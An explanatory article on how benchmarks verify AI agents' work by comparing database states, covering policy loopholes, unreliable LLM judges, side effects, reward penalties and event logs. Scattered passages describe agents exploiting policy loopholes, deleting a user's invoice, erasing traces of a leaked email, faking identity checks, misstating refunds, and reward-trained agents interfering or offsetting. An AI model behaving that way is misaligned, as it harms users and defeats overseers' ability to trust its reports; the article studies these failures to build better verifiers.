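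The disagreement is about whether the policy forbids a procedure or a result. Two possible conditions make the difference clear:

- If a reservation is basic economy in the *initial* state, its flights must not change.
- If a reservation is basic economy in the *final* state, its flights must be the same as in the initial state.

The condition on the initial state rules out every version of the upgrade route. The condition on the final state allows the route if the customer stays in the higher class, but not if they move back down.

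Anthropic found another loophole, in which the model cancelled a ticket and booked a new one. Neither condition covers this, because a new reservation has no earlier flights to compare. The author would need a separate condition, but it couldn't simply forbid cancelling and rebooking, since the policy allows passengers to cancel basic economy tickets within 24 hours of booking, and one of τ-bench's own customers asks to cancel and rebook if a change is impossible.

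Under the policy as written, the condition on the final state is fairer. An agent can't be expected to enforce a purpose it hasn't been told about, especially when the text explicitly allows each step. A refusal should also pass, because the policy doesn't require the agent to suggest an upgrade. The task then has at least two acceptable outcomes, and a single reference state can't represent both.

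If the airline wants to prevent all such changes, it is better to fix the policy. Anthropic found that the behaviour disappeared when the policy stated that it was meant to prevent any route to a modification. The stricter condition would then be correct, and the agent would have a fair chance to meet it.

Anthropic also wrote a corrected version of the airline tasks, on which Opus 4.5's score rose from 70.1% to 87.8%. Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, rose from 70% to 77.4%, so two models that had looked equal were now about ten points apart. The corrections covered other errors too, so these figures don't show how much the loopholes mattered. Anthropic had an interest in the result, although it submitted the changes to the benchmark's creators for review.

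### Letting a model judge

Some sets of acceptable outcomes are too varied to define with conditions or tests. If an agent has to write a polite reply to a complaint, no program can easily check whether the reply is good enough. A developer can instead give a language model the task, the expected result and the agent's work, and ask it whether the work is acceptable. The model can recognise a valid solution that nobody anticipated, but its decisions may be unreliable.

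Zhang and colleagues tested the judge used by MCP-Atlas, a benchmark in which agents use real online tools to answer questions. The judge compares the agent's answer with a list of factual claims from the reference answer, and its instructions allow numbers to differ by up to 5%. The researchers gave it inputs for which they knew the right verdict:

| Input | Right result | Tasks with a different result, out of 500 |
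|---|---|---|
| The reference claims, word for word | All claims fulfilled | 25 |
| The same input twice | The same verdict both times | 72 |
| A correct paraphrase of the reference | Pass | 47 |
| Numbers that are 4% off | Pass | 100 |
| Numbers that are 6% off | Fail | 40 |

The verdict changed on 72 tasks even though the researchers had set the model's temperature to zero, which should make its output as predictable as possible. The 25 failures on the reference claims mean that the judge doesn't apply an equivalence relation, because any equivalence relation treats everything as equivalent to itself.

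Some of the 47 rejected paraphrases may come from tasks on which the judge also rejected the original wording, or from verdicts that would have changed on a second attempt, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of paraphrasing alone. The inputs were also artificial, and the MCP-Atlas judge grades written answers, so a judge that reads a state diff might do better or worse.

The errors on numbers are the easiest to avoid. A model can find the relevant number in the answer, and a program can check whether it is within 5% of the reference. Taking the majority verdict from repeated judgments would also reduce random variation, but it wouldn't correct an error the model makes consistently.

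### Inferring the state as well as the verdict

Chuang and colleagues at PayPal use models for even more of the process. Their *proxy state evaluation* has no database. The scenario's author specifies the customer's goal, the initial facts, the expected final state and the expected behaviour of the agent. One model plays the customer and others simulate the tools. Another language model, the *state tracker*, reads the conversation and the tool results and infers what the database would contain. A judge then compares this inferred state and the agent's messages with the scenario.

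For example, if the agent asks a tool to add $100 to an account, the tracker raises the balance only if the tool's response indicates success. After each step, the tracker rereads the whole history instead of updating its previous answer, so an early mistake doesn't carry over automatically. The simulated tools read from the inferred state, so a later request for the balance should return the new amount.

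The benchmark has 208 scenarios, 51 of them for testing. The judge agreed with human experts in more than 90% of cases. The simulated tools produced unsupported information in 1.33% of cases and the simulated customer in 0.67%. Both rates rose when the researchers removed facts from the scenarios, so the person writing a scenario still needs to write a detailed specification, even though they don't have to build a database.

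A judge that disagrees with experts in up to one case in ten can still rank models correctly if its mistakes affect them all equally. It is less suitable for deciding whether a particular run succeeded. The agreement rate is also weak evidence of the tracker's accuracy, because there is no real database to compare the inferred state with.

Proxy states are most useful for testing an agent before its tools exist, since a developer can describe a planned payment service and start testing immediately. Once the service is running, its database is better evidence of what happened. If a payment tool returns a success message but fails to save the payment, the tracker will record a payment that never happened.

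## Detecting side effects among everything else that changed

A description of acceptable outcomes has to cover the changes the agent must make and the far larger set of things that must stay the same. In the invoice task, the agent moves three files and writes one, but a real computer holds hundreds of thousands of other files that the agent could damage.

### The frame problem

In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this difficulty, which they called the *frame problem*, while trying to express in logic how actions change the world. A rule that gives an action's effects doesn't imply that everything else stays the same. In one of their examples, a person looks up a number in a telephone book and then makes a call. To prove that the plan works, McCarthy and Hayes had to add the assumption that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. With 50 actions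 and 1,000 facts, a complete description might need 50,000 such assumptions.

Specifications of computer programs can have the same gap. Suppose a procedure has to raise one employee's salary by 5%, and its specification requires only that the new salary is 1.05 times the old one. A program that gives the raise and sets everyone else's salary to zero meets the specification. The specification has a *postcondition*, which states the required result, but lacks a *frame condition*, which states that everything else must stay the same.

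The usual solution is to list what the procedure may modify and require everything else to keep its value. Here the list has one entry, this employee's salary, and it replaces a separate assumption for every other employee. In a 1995 study of the frame problem in program specifications, Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter also considered the reverse approach, which states the only circumstances in which each item may change. For example, if a salary has changed, someone must have requested a raise for that employee. This form suits a state diff because a verifier can start from each change and look for an explanation.

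Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, uses the same two terms for agent tasks. If Δ is the state diff, R the required changes, P the permitted ones and I the ignored ones, a run passes when

R ⊆ Δ (postcondition)

Δ ⊆ R ∪ P ∪ I (frame condition)

A run passes if its diff contains every required change and no changes outside the three sets. If a task has several acceptable outcomes, each has its own set of required changes R, and the run has to satisfy both conditions for one of them.

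### How Agent-Diff accounts for every change

Agent-Diff (Pysklo et al.), whose assertion format appeared in the table of conditions for the invoice task, checks both conditions. It has 224 tasks in copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. Language models drafted the tasks and their assertions, and people reviewed them. Every run starts with a fresh database, and Agent-Diff computes the state diff from snapshots of all its tables.

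Each task has a set of assertions and a list of ignored fields, such as `updated_at`, which holds the time a record was last saved. The closed-world rule then sorts runs into clean and unclean ones:

clean = 1 if every change matches an assertion or involves only ignored fields, and 0 otherwise

score = clean × number of assertions that hold

A run passes if it is clean and all its assertions hold.

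Suppose an issue tracker holds 200 issues, and the instruction is "assign issues 14 and 27 to Priya, delete issue 31, which is a duplicate, and create an issue called 'Update login page'". The author writes three assertions:

1. Two issues were updated, numbers 14 and 27, and their assignee is now Priya.
2. One issue was deleted, number 31.
3. One issue was added, with the title "Update login page".

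The only ignored field is `updated_at`. After the run, the tracker again holds 200 issues, but the diff lists six changed records:

| Change | Issue | Fields that differ | What explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated | 14 | `assignee`, `updated_at` | Assertion 1 and the ignored field |
| Updated | 27 | `assignee`, `updated_at` | Assertion 1 and the ignored field |
| Deleted | 31 | – | Assertion 2 |
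| Added | 201 | All | Assertion 3 |
| Updated | 8 | `updated_at` | The ignored field |
| Updated | 19 | `priority`, `updated_at` | Nothing explains `priority` |

All three assertions hold, but the agent lowered the priority of issue 19, so the run is not clean and scores 0 out of 3, the same as an agent that did nothing. A second run that differs only in leaving issue 19 alone scores 3 and passes. A third that leaves issue 19 alone but does not create the new issue scores 2 and fails. Together, the three runs score 5 out of 9, or 55.6%, with a pass rate of 33.3%. On the benchmark itself, nine models scored between 38.0 and 88.1 without documentation for the services. The best, DeepSeek-v3.2, passed 76% of the tasks.

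A verifier has to apply the rule field by field. If the first assertion accounted for every change to issue 14, the agent could also change its priority and still pass. Added records need more thought, because all their fields are new. The third assertion specifies only the new issue's title, so the agent could mark the issue urgent or assign it to anyone. The author has to decide which of the other fields may take any value.

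### Runs D and F

In the invoice task, the four kinds of change look like this:

| Kind of change | How the verifier treats it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Required | Fails the run if it is missing | The three March invoices move to the archive |
| Permitted | Allows it within stated limits | Subfolders for each supplier |
| Ignored | Leaves its value out of the comparison | The modification time of `summary.csv` |
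| Forbidden | Fails the run | An email to an outside address |

Run F did everything in the instruction but also deleted the April invoice. The instruction covers only March invoices and gives no reason to delete anything, so the deletion is forbidden. F fails even though it completed the task, because the user has lost an invoice they may still have to pay.

Run D left a file called `run.log` in the top folder. Nobody asked for the log, but command-line programs often write one, and it may help the user see what the agent did. D should pass. The log should be a permitted change rather than an ignored one, because a permitted change can have limits. For example, the verifier can allow one new log file of up to 100 kilobytes in the top folder, provided it contains no passwords or access keys. D is still a different outcome from A because the folder holds an extra file. An author who wants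 no extra files should say so in the instruction, so that the agent knows to clean up.

The verdicts on D and F depend on how a verifier treats changes that its author didn't think of. *AgentSkiller* (2026), which generates training tasks for agents, compares the agent's diff with the diff from a reference solution and requires only that

Δ(reference) ⊆ Δ(agent)

This rule checks the postcondition but not the frame condition. It is meant to allow valid extra operations, and it does accept D. But it also accepts F, because F's diff contains every change in A's diff plus one deletion. *AgentSkiller* has a separate check on tool calls that allows extra calls only if they don't harm the state, so that check would have to catch the deletion. If the author forgets about log files, Agent-Diff's rule rejects D as well as F.

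The closed-world rule is the better default because its mistakes are easier to find. When it rejects a correct run, the diff contains the exact change that caused the failure, and the author can decide whether to permit it. When a rule without a frame condition accepts a harmful run, the run looks like any other success, so nobody has a reason to examine it. The closed-world rule takes more maintenance, though. If an application update adds a field that changes on every save, all runs will fail until someone edits the specification, but the problem will be obvious.

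### Duplicates and extra fields

A verifier can check for collateral changes and still miss some. AppWorld's tests check which database tables changed and whether the agent edited or deleted any existing records. In one task described by Abrich, an agent has to use a payment app to request money from coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The reference solution sends three requests. If an agent sends the last one twice, one coworker receives two requests for the same meal.

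The tests pass this run despite the duplicate request. The duplicate is a new record in a table that was supposed to change, and adding it did not edit or delete any existing request. The tests also check the amount of each new request, but they match requests by recipient, so the duplicate and the original count as one entry. A similar gap in another group of tasks let an agent add the same song to a queue twice.

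Duplicates like this are realistic, because an agent may repeat an operation when it can't tell whether the first attempt worked. Abrich fixed both gaps by adding a check on the number of new records. The new tests rejected the duplicates and still accepted the correct runs. Agent-Diff's format makes such gaps less likely, since every assertion includes an expected number.

Counting misses some side effects. In an earlier run of the song task, an agent filled the queue and also started playing the music, and both the original and the corrected tests accepted this. Whether the playback matters depends on the user's situation. For example, it could interrupt a meeting.

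WorkArena, a benchmark of browser tasks in the business software ServiceNow, can miss unwanted changes to a form. Its form verifier compares the saved values of the fields named in the task, but relies on a script in the web page to detect changes to any other field. The script stores its warning in the page, and the warning can disappear before the verifier reads it because submitting the form loads a new page. Checking the saved record for extra changes is safer because the record remains after submission.

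### ThinkingBox and the complete database

ThinkingBox avoids both gaps by comparing the complete database with a reference state. In the hotel task from Microsoft's article, where the agent never entered the guest's request, only two records should change. The booking's empty list of special requests should gain "Quiet room away from elevators and ice machines", and the support ticket should go from open to solved, with the resolution "modification-completed".

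The article includes two ways to test this. The first checks only the values in the booking and the ticket, so an agent that made both changes and then cancelled another guest's booking would pass. The second compares a hash of the whole database with the hash of the expected one, so the same agent would fail. An author who writes only the first kind of test has specified what must be true of the booking and the ticket at the end (a postcondition), but not that everything else must stay unchanged (a frame condition).

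Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, describe the full design. The benchmark has 507 tasks for five fictional companies, including a shop, a hotel business and a bank. After each run, a program extracts the side effects and a set of checks c1 to cm examines the result:

V = c1 × c2 × … × cm

Each check returns 0 or 1, and a single failed check fails the run. Every task includes the database comparison, and 30 tasks also check the agent's final message. When the databases don't match, the verifier reports wrong values, missing records and extra records separately, which makes the failure easier to understand than it would be from a hash mismatch alone.

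The best model, Claude Opus 5, passed 66.50% of its runs. It passed all 20 attempts on 241 of the 507 tasks and failed all 20 on 106. Kimi-K3 passed at least once on 476 tasks, compared with 401 for Claude Opus 5, but passed all 20 attempts on only 68.

Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models and found unintended extra records or effects in 34,575 of them (43.30%). Some of these runs may also have missed a required change, because a single mistake can do both. For example, an agent that creates a ticket for the wrong customer leaves one extra ticket and one missing ticket. But only 20,250 failures had something missing, so at least 14,325 (17.9% of all failures) had extra effects and nothing missing. In 67.24% of the failed runs, the agent had changed something, its last tool call returned no explicit error, and it ended the conversation normally, so the run looked successful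 from the outside.

ThinkingBox gives each task one reference state and permits no deviation from it. This strictness limits the tasks it can cover, so Li and colleagues left out workflows with several defensible resolutions, much as *SpreadsheetBench 2* does.

### When a timestamp is evidence

In the issue tracker example, Agent-Diff's rule accepted the change to issue 8 because only `updated_at` differed. The new timestamps on issues 14 and 27 are expected because the agent had to save those issues, but it had no reason to save issue 8.

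The agent may have opened issue 8 and saved it without editing anything. It may have changed the priority and then changed it back, which may have sent two emails to people who follow the issue. Or it may have altered something the snapshot doesn't cover, such as an attachment in a separate file store. The timestamp is the only trace any of these would leave in the diff, and the ignore list removes it.

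An ignore list should therefore depend on the record as well as the field. For timestamps, a suitable rule is:

ignore `updated_at` on a record only if the diff contains another required or permitted change to that record

This rule accepts the new times on issues 14 and 27 and flags the one on issue 8. It needs exceptions for records that the application updates by itself. For example, adding an issue to a project may also update the project's timestamp. The author can find these exceptions by running the reference solution and checking which records changed only in their timestamp.

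The same reasoning applies to other fields. A new `last_login` value is normal for the account the agent uses, but on another person's account it suggests that the agent logged in as that person. A document's version number should increase if the agent had to edit the document, and stay the same if it only had to read it.

ThinkingBox instead sets its tasks at a fixed time, so a verifier can compare timestamps exactly rather than ignore them. In one retail task, a customer asks about a package that never arrived, although the carrier marked it as delivered. The shop's policy requires the agent to put the support ticket on hold, so the reference state contains the new status and an `updated_at` value of 13:00:10 on 1 October 2025. An agent that only looked up the ticket left the old status and timestamp in place, and the verifier reported both differences. A fixed clock also makes unwanted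 saves detectable, because saving a record changes its timestamp from the original value to the time of the task. If the clock has to run, the record-dependent rule is the next best choice.

### Notifications, analytics and caches

When Pysklo and colleagues copied the four services, they left out some of what the real services do internally. They describe notifications, analytics and caching as "invisible to the agent and irrelevant for evaluation". The first half of this is reasonable as a claim about what the copies have to return to the agent. If a copy gives the same responses as the real service, an agent can't tell them apart, and the benchmark can compare how well different models use the service.

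Whether a difference between final states can be ignored depends on everyone who might notice it later, and the agent is rarely the most important of them. Suppose an agent creates a calendar event with 40 guests on the wrong day, notices the mistake, deletes the event and creates it again on the right day. The final calendar matches the reference state, but in a real company, 40 people may have received an invitation, a cancellation and another invitation.

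Notifications can be part of the task. Google Calendar lets a program choose whether to notify guests when it creates an event, so a user can say "put this in everyone's calendar, but don't send invitations until I've confirmed the room". Two runs that differ only in this setting leave the same event in the calendar, but only one of them follows the instruction.

Analytics matter less often, since an agent that adds one to a page's view count usually does no harm. But some records of reading affect other people. If an agent opens a message and the service marks it as read, the sender may believe the user has seen it, and the user may never notice that it arrived. Caches come closest to fitting the premise because they normally affect only how fast a program responds. But a cache that keeps old data can cause errors, such as a shop page that still shows the old price after the agent has changed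 it.

An agent's observations are also weak evidence that nothing else changed. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) includes instructions for a model that checks another agent's predictions about the effects of its actions. According to these instructions, a tool may return only "success" without showing changes to other fields, and "thin feedback does not prove nothing else changed".

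The two outcomes are different because the 40 guests received emails in only one of them. It may be unfair to blame the agent for a notification that neither the instruction nor the documentation mentioned, but that affects how we judge the agent, not whether the outcomes are the same.

A benchmark can cover notifications without sending any. The copy of the calendar service can write each notification to an *outbox* table, with its recipient, subject and text. New rows in that table appear in the state diff, and the author can require, permit or forbid them like any other change. The responses the agent receives from the service stay the same.

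### Effects outside the snapshot

A verifier can catch run H's leak only if the snapshot includes the email program's sent messages, and only because the agent used that program. If the agent had uploaded the invoices to a website from the command line, the sent folder would be empty.

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) deals with effects on remote services for a different purpose. It describes a system that lets agents and users return to an earlier state after a mistake. Local state is easier to save because the system controls the files and running programs. A remote service belongs to someone else and may have no way to save or restore its data. In one example, an agent corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. If a user restores only the local files, the report disappears but the database changes remain.

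*Planarian* sends the agent's supported requests to remote services through a *proxy*, a program that passes them on and keeps a record. For each change, it stores a *compensating action*, an operation that reverses the change. For example, before the agent updates a database row, the proxy saves the old values so it can write them back later.

Evaluators can also use such a proxy's record to extend the state diff to services they can't snapshot. The proxy only records requests that go through it, so the environment has to block every other connection. Agent-Diff's environment intercepts all network traffic and sends it to local copies of the services, so nothing the agent does can reach a real one.

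A compensating action doesn't always restore the earlier outcome. A deleted database row can be restored with the same values, but someone who has read an email still knows what it said. Some systems hold an agent's actions until a person approves or cancels them, but Guo and colleagues point out that this can't undo effects already released. A verifier should therefore treat a sent message or a payment as a lasting change, even if the agent later sends a correction or receives a refund.

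### What to compare the final state with

So far the state diff has compared the final state with the initial one. This works if the agent is the only source of change, as in Agent-Diff's isolated databases, but it fails in a shared or live system. If a colleague adds a file to `inbox` while the agent is sorting invoices, the diff includes that file, and the agent fails under the closed-world rule for a change it didn't make.

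An evaluator could instead compare the final state with the one that would have existed if the agent had done nothing. In principle the colleague's file appears in both states and drops out of the comparison. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied these choices for agents that learn from rewards. They subtract a penalty for side effects from the agent's reward:

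reward = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

Here d measures how far the current state is from the baseline, and β sets how much that distance counts. Experiments in small grid worlds showed that a poorly chosen baseline can encourage bad behaviour.

In one test environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, and the agent can walk to its goal without touching the dish. If the side-effect penalty uses the starting state as its baseline, it rises when the person eats the sushi, because nobody can restore the dish. The agent therefore takes the sushi off the belt to avoid the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*. Similarly, an office agent trained with a verifier that compares the final state with the initial one could learn to delete a colleague's new file so that it doesn't appear in the diff.

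In another grid world, a conveyor belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent receives a reward for taking it off. If the baseline is a world in which the agent did nothing, the vase breaks there. The saved vase then counts as a difference at every later step, so the agent takes the vase off the belt, collects its reward and puts it back so that it breaks, a behavior called *offsetting*.

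The same problem can make a verifier reject correct work. Suppose a user asks an agent to renew a subscription that expires at midnight, and the service will delete the user's 500 stored photos if it lapses. The next morning, the evaluator compares the agent's database with a baseline copy in which the agent did nothing. The photos exist only in the agent's copy, so the closed-world rule treats them as unexplained additions unless the author anticipated this. Comparing with the initial state gives the right answer here, because the photos were there from the start.

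A third option is to compare the results of each action with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only that action. The penalty for moving the vase then applies once, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. But this *stepwise* baseline misses delayed effects. If an agent puts an intact vase on the belt and it breaks a few steps later, it also breaks in the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues solve this by letting both versions of the world continue without further actions and comparing them at later times too.

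An agent might schedule an email for the next morning or create a rule that deletes old files every night. Evaluators can detect these delayed effects by copying the environment, moving the copy's clock forward by a day and comparing again. This is especially useful when the snapshot doesn't include the application's stored schedules.

"Doing nothing" is also hard to define for an agent that works in several steps. Krakovna and colleagues assume an action that has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. If an agent has withdrawn money from one account and not yet paid it into another, switching it off leaves the money missing. Completing the transfer would then look like a deviation from the baseline, even though it is harmless. Other people also complicate the comparison, because they may act differently in the two versions, either for reasons unrelated to the agent or in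 response to it, as when a colleague answers its question.

For a benchmark, the simplest solution is to isolate the environment and use the initial state as the baseline. The evaluator can also run the environment once without an agent for as long as a typical run takes. Any changes during that run come from clocks or scheduled jobs, and the benchmark's author can permit them. In a live system, the agent should have its own user account, so that the application's history shows who made each change. The evaluator can then set aside the colleague's file without guessing what would have happened without the agent. The evaluator still needs to check changes made under system accounts, because these may include the application's automatic responses to the agent.

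### How bad a side effect is

Agent-Diff gives a score of zero both to an agent that changes one issue's priority and to one that deletes 100 issues. This is fine for a verdict, but as a training reward, it gives an agent that has already made one unwanted change no reason to avoid making more. Krakovna and colleagues found the same fault in penalties that depend only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, since the penalty is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred.

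Their alternative, *relative reachability*, measures how many possible states the agent has put out of reach:

d(s, b) = average over all states x of max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0)

Here s is the current state, b is the baseline, and R(s, x) measures how easily the agent could get from s to x, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can reach x from s and 0 if it can't.

For example, a folder might hold two files that the agent can delete but not recreate. The folder has four possible states: both files, only the first, only the second, or neither. From the baseline, with both files present, the agent can reach all four. After it deletes one file, it can no longer reach two of the four, so the penalty is 0.5. After it deletes both, it can no longer reach three, so the penalty is 0.75. The simpler measure would give 1 in both cases.

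Relative reachability distinguishes run D from run F. Anyone can delete the log that D left, so every state is still reachable and the penalty is zero. F's deletion makes every state that contains the April invoice unreachable, unless there is a backup. But run E, which failed the task, also gets a penalty of zero because someone can delete the extra copies. Relative reachability measures lasting damage, so it can't replace a check of whether the agent did what the user asked.

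The measure also becomes less informative as the damage grows. Each deletion of an independent file halves the number of states the agent can still reach, so the penalty is about 0.999 after ten deletions and can barely rise further. The measure counts every file equally, so it penalizes losing a signed contract as much as losing an old draft. An office computer, unlike a small grid world, also has too many possible states to list. For agents in real applications, it is more practical to report each forbidden change separately, noting whether it can be undone and whom it affects.

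## When the path to a final state matters

So far, an agent's steps have counted only if they made the state after the run different from the state before it. This usually works well, and it lets a verifier accept methods its author never thought of. But people can object to a step even when it leaves no such difference.

### The case for ignoring the path

If a verifier judges only the end state, two runs that start in the same state and finish in the same state always get the same verdict. The case for this has three premises:

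1. The user asked for a result and doesn't mind how the agent gets it.
2. If the agent does something that anyone could object to, the final state will be different.
3. Rules about the steps would reject correct runs, because nobody can list every valid route in advance.

The third premise is well supported, since graders that compared tool calls with a reference sequence failed many correct runs. The first premise holds for most requests. For example, someone who wants three invoices in an archive folder doesn't care whether the agent moves them one at a time or with a script. But the premise fails when the method is part of the request, as in "ask me before you delete anything".

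The second premise is the weakest. In run H of the invoice example, the only trace of the email to an outside address is the copy in the sent folder. If the agent also deleted that copy and emptied the trash, every file and stored email would match run A's, but a stranger would still have the invoices.

The same problem arises when an agent deletes a record and then restores it. Suppose an agent working in a shop's database deletes customer 17's record by mistake, notices three minutes later and writes it back with the same identifier and values. The state diff is empty. The mistake has no consequences in a test database, where nobody tries to log in during those three minutes, but in a real shop the customer might have been paying for an order. The agent could also have crashed before restoring the record, and the shop would have lost it for good.

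Treating two runs of a task as having the same outcome when their final states are identical is safe as long as the correct verdict depends only on the initial and final states. These two cases show that the verdict can also depend on what happened in between, so runs that end in identical states can deserve different verdicts.

### Adding the history to the state

The standard repair is to make the history part of the state. The environment keeps an *event log* ℓ, which is empty at the start, and adds an entry e to it after every action:

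(s, ℓ) → (s′, ℓ followed by e)

The verifier then compares pairs (sT, ℓT) instead of final states alone. The log of an agent that deleted and restored the customer contains "delete customer 17" and "create customer 17", while the log of an agent that left the record alone contains neither. Any rule about recorded steps becomes a rule about the extended final state, so the earlier definitions of acceptance and equivalence still apply. In ThinkingBox, the business benchmark by Li and colleagues, the state likewise includes an event log, along with the company's databases, the simulated customer's private information and the status of the run.

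The environment has to write this log, and the agent must not be able to edit it. Otherwise an agent that can empty a trash folder could also delete the log entry for the email.

The repair has a serious drawback if the log covers everything. In Run A, the agent made four changes: it moved three invoices and wrote a summary. Once it has read the totals, it can make these changes in 24 different orders, each of which produces a different log. If the log also includes reading, an agent that opens an invoice twice reaches a different outcome from one that opens it once. Comparing complete logs is the same as requiring an exact match with a reference sequence, a method that graders abandoned.

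An evaluator can leave out events that nobody would object to, such as opening a file the agent was allowed to read. The evaluator still needs a rule for the order of the remaining events.

### When two orders are the same history

Computer scientists who study programs that run side by side have a precise rule for this, which Mazurkiewicz sets out in *Introduction to Trace Theory*. It starts from a list of *independent* pairs of actions, which can change places without affecting each other. If a and b are independent, then

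u a b v ≡ u b a v

where u is everything that happened before them and v is everything after. Two histories are equivalent if a series of such swaps turns one into the other. The resulting equivalence class is a *Mazurkiewicz trace*. Actions that aren't independent are *dependent*, and *Resourceful Traces for Commuting Processes* (2025) gives writing to the same location in memory as an example.

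Lecture slides by Mikulski (2023) illustrate this with a program of five steps, in which the first and last are the same:

- a: x = x + 1
- b: y = y + 3
- c: z = 2x
- d: y = y + z
- a: x = x + 1

Two steps are independent here if neither changes a variable that the other uses, so step *a* is independent of *b* and *d*, and step *b* is independent of *c*. The steps can be arranged in 60 distinct orders, seven of which are equivalent to the original: *abcda*, *bacda*, *acbda*, *bacad*, *abcad*, *acbad* and *acabd*.

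If all three variables start at 0, each of these orders ends with x = 2, y = 5 and z = 2. Running c first gives z = 0 and y = 3, so that order is a different history with a different result. The order acdba runs d before b. These steps are dependent, so this is also a different history, but it reaches the same final state because both steps only add to y. Along the way, y is 2 when it would otherwise have been at least 3, which would matter if y were the balance of an account with a minimum of 3.

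*Finite products in commutative monoids* (2026) describes traces as lying between lists and multisets. If no two actions are independent, the whole order matters, as in a list. If all actions are independent of one another, only the number of times each one occurs matters, as in a multiset.

For agents, dependence can come from rules as well as from shared data. Suppose a shop requires an identity check (v) before any change to an account, and a customer wants a refund (r) and a new phone number on file (p). The refund and the phone number are independent of each other, but both depend on the check. The six possible orders form four classes:

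| Orders | What happened |
|---|---|
| vrp, vpr | The agent checked the customer's identity before making any changes |
| rvp | The agent gave the refund before the check |
| pvr | The agent changed the phone number before the check |
| rpv, prv | The agent made both changes before the check |

If the database stores only whether a check took place, all six orderings leave it in the same state. The software would accept any of them. Only the shop's policy makes the order matter, so an evaluator can't tell from the software alone whether it does.

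A fixed list of independent pairs can't express a dependence that holds only in some states. For example, two purchases may be independent when a gift card covers both, but not when it covers only one. Equivalent histories must also contain exactly the same actions, so a trace excludes histories that reach the same final state through different actions.

*Coarser Equivalences for Causal Concurrency* (2022) explains that a *partial order*, which states only which events must come before which others, fully represents a trace. An author can therefore give a partial order instead of listing every equivalent order. Two agent benchmarks use this idea.

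### Milestones in ToolSandbox

Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *ToolSandbox*, present a benchmark from Apple with 1,032 scenarios and 34 tools. The author of each scenario defines *milestones*, which are events that must happen, and says which of them have to come first. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to send a text message while the phone's mobile service is off. There are four milestones:

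1. The settings show that mobile service is on.
2. The agent has called `search_contacts` with the right arguments, before or after milestone 1.
3. The agent has called `send_message` with the right arguments, after milestones 1 and 2.
4. The message database contains a text to the right number with roughly the right content, after milestone 3.

The verifier compares each turn of the conversation with each milestone and scores the match from 0 to 1. It then looks for the assignment of turns to milestones that follows the milestones' order and has the highest average score. An agent can try to send the message, get an error, turn on the service and try again without losing marks.

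There are also *minefields*, which are events that must not happen. If a run matches one, its whole score becomes 0. One scenario asks for a calculation with the current time but gives the agent no way to find out the time. GPT-4 made up a time and triggered a minefield by calling the calculation tool.

Steps between the milestones don't count, so the method is tolerant of different paths. But an agent that sends the right text and then also sends it to a second person still gets full marks, unless the task author defined a minefield for that. A specification without a frame condition has the same gap, because it doesn't rule out changes it leaves unmentioned.

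Some milestones also require more than the user asked for. If an agent found the phone number in an old message and never called `search_contacts`, the correct text would still reach the right person, but the run could score at most 0.75. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that writing mandatory intermediate milestones takes deep knowledge of the tools and many revisions. They also leave out mandatory confirmation and authentication, which are among the best reasons to check the order of steps.

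### Write actions in Gaia2

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) takes a stricter approach. This benchmark from Meta has 1,120 scenarios on a simulated smartphone. Its verifier ignores actions that only read information, so extra searches don't count against an agent. Actions that change something have to match the scenario's reference actions, which form a partial order. If A and B both depend only on C, the verifier accepts both C-A-B and C-B-A.

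The verifier first checks that the agent called each writing tool the same number of times as in the reference. It then pairs each reference action with one of the agent's. Values such as an email's identifier must match exactly, while a language model compares flexible text such as the body of a message. For each pair, the verifier also checks that the agent's action came after the actions it depends on. Some scenarios also set a time for an action, and the agent may act up to 5 seconds before it or 25 seconds after.

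This structured verifier agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 runs. Of the runs it accepted, 99% were correct, but it rejected about 5% of the correct runs. A language model that received all the actions and criteria at once agreed with the labels on 72% of the runs, and only 53% of the runs it accepted were correct.

Froger and colleagues note that their method can distinguish an agent that puts a calendar event in the wrong place and then corrects it from one that gets it right the first time. It would also catch the deleted and restored customer, because the two extra writes would change the counts. But under the same rule, an agent fails if it fixes its own harmless typo in a draft. The method also treats no two writing actions as equivalent, so an agent fails if it uses the Messages app where the reference used Chats. Failing the agent for this is fair only if the user named Chats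 or clearly preferred it.

### An identity check that only the log shows

Many businesses already keep event logs in their databases because they need to show later what their staff did. With such a log, a rule about the path becomes an ordinary check on the final state.

An example is banking task 23 in τ²-bench, where a run failed once the record of the identity check was removed. Zhang and colleagues also tested two verifiers that coding agents had written for this task. The verifier from plain OpenCode accepted either a new entry in the bank's verification history or a conversation in which the agent asked for identifying details and the customer gave them. It passed the edited run because the customer still gave her date of birth and address. The verifier from Veritas accepted only the history entry, so it failed the run.

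An agent can hear a customer's date of birth without comparing it with the one on file, so the customer might think the agent had checked her identity in both runs. Without a database entry, the bank can't show an auditor that anyone made the comparison. Zhang and colleagues add that a transcript is the easiest evidence for an agent to fake. But an agent could also record a check that it never made, so the safest verifier requires the entry and then searches the conversation for the questions that should have led to it.

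### Messages are events too

An agent's message is weak evidence of what happened in a database, but sending the message is also an action with its own effects. Suppose an agent refunds a hotel guest €80 but tells her that €180 is on its way. The database is correct, but the guest may spend money she doesn't have.

In ThinkingBox, 30 tasks (5.9% of the total) check the agent's final message. Their rules cover what the agent must disclose, what it must keep confidential, and whether its account matches what it did. The other 477 tasks don't check the message, even though it can matter there too, so an agent that updates the database correctly but misinforms the customer still passes.

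Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how often this kind of thing happens. They use the term *corrupt success* for a run that reaches the correct final state but breaks a rule along the way. Three models attempted the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench four times each. GPT-5 then read the transcripts and answered six questions about each run:

- Did the agent's actions follow the policy?
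- Did it describe the policy correctly?
- Did it do what it said it had done?
- Did it report data from its tools correctly?
- Did it respect the customer's stated wishes?
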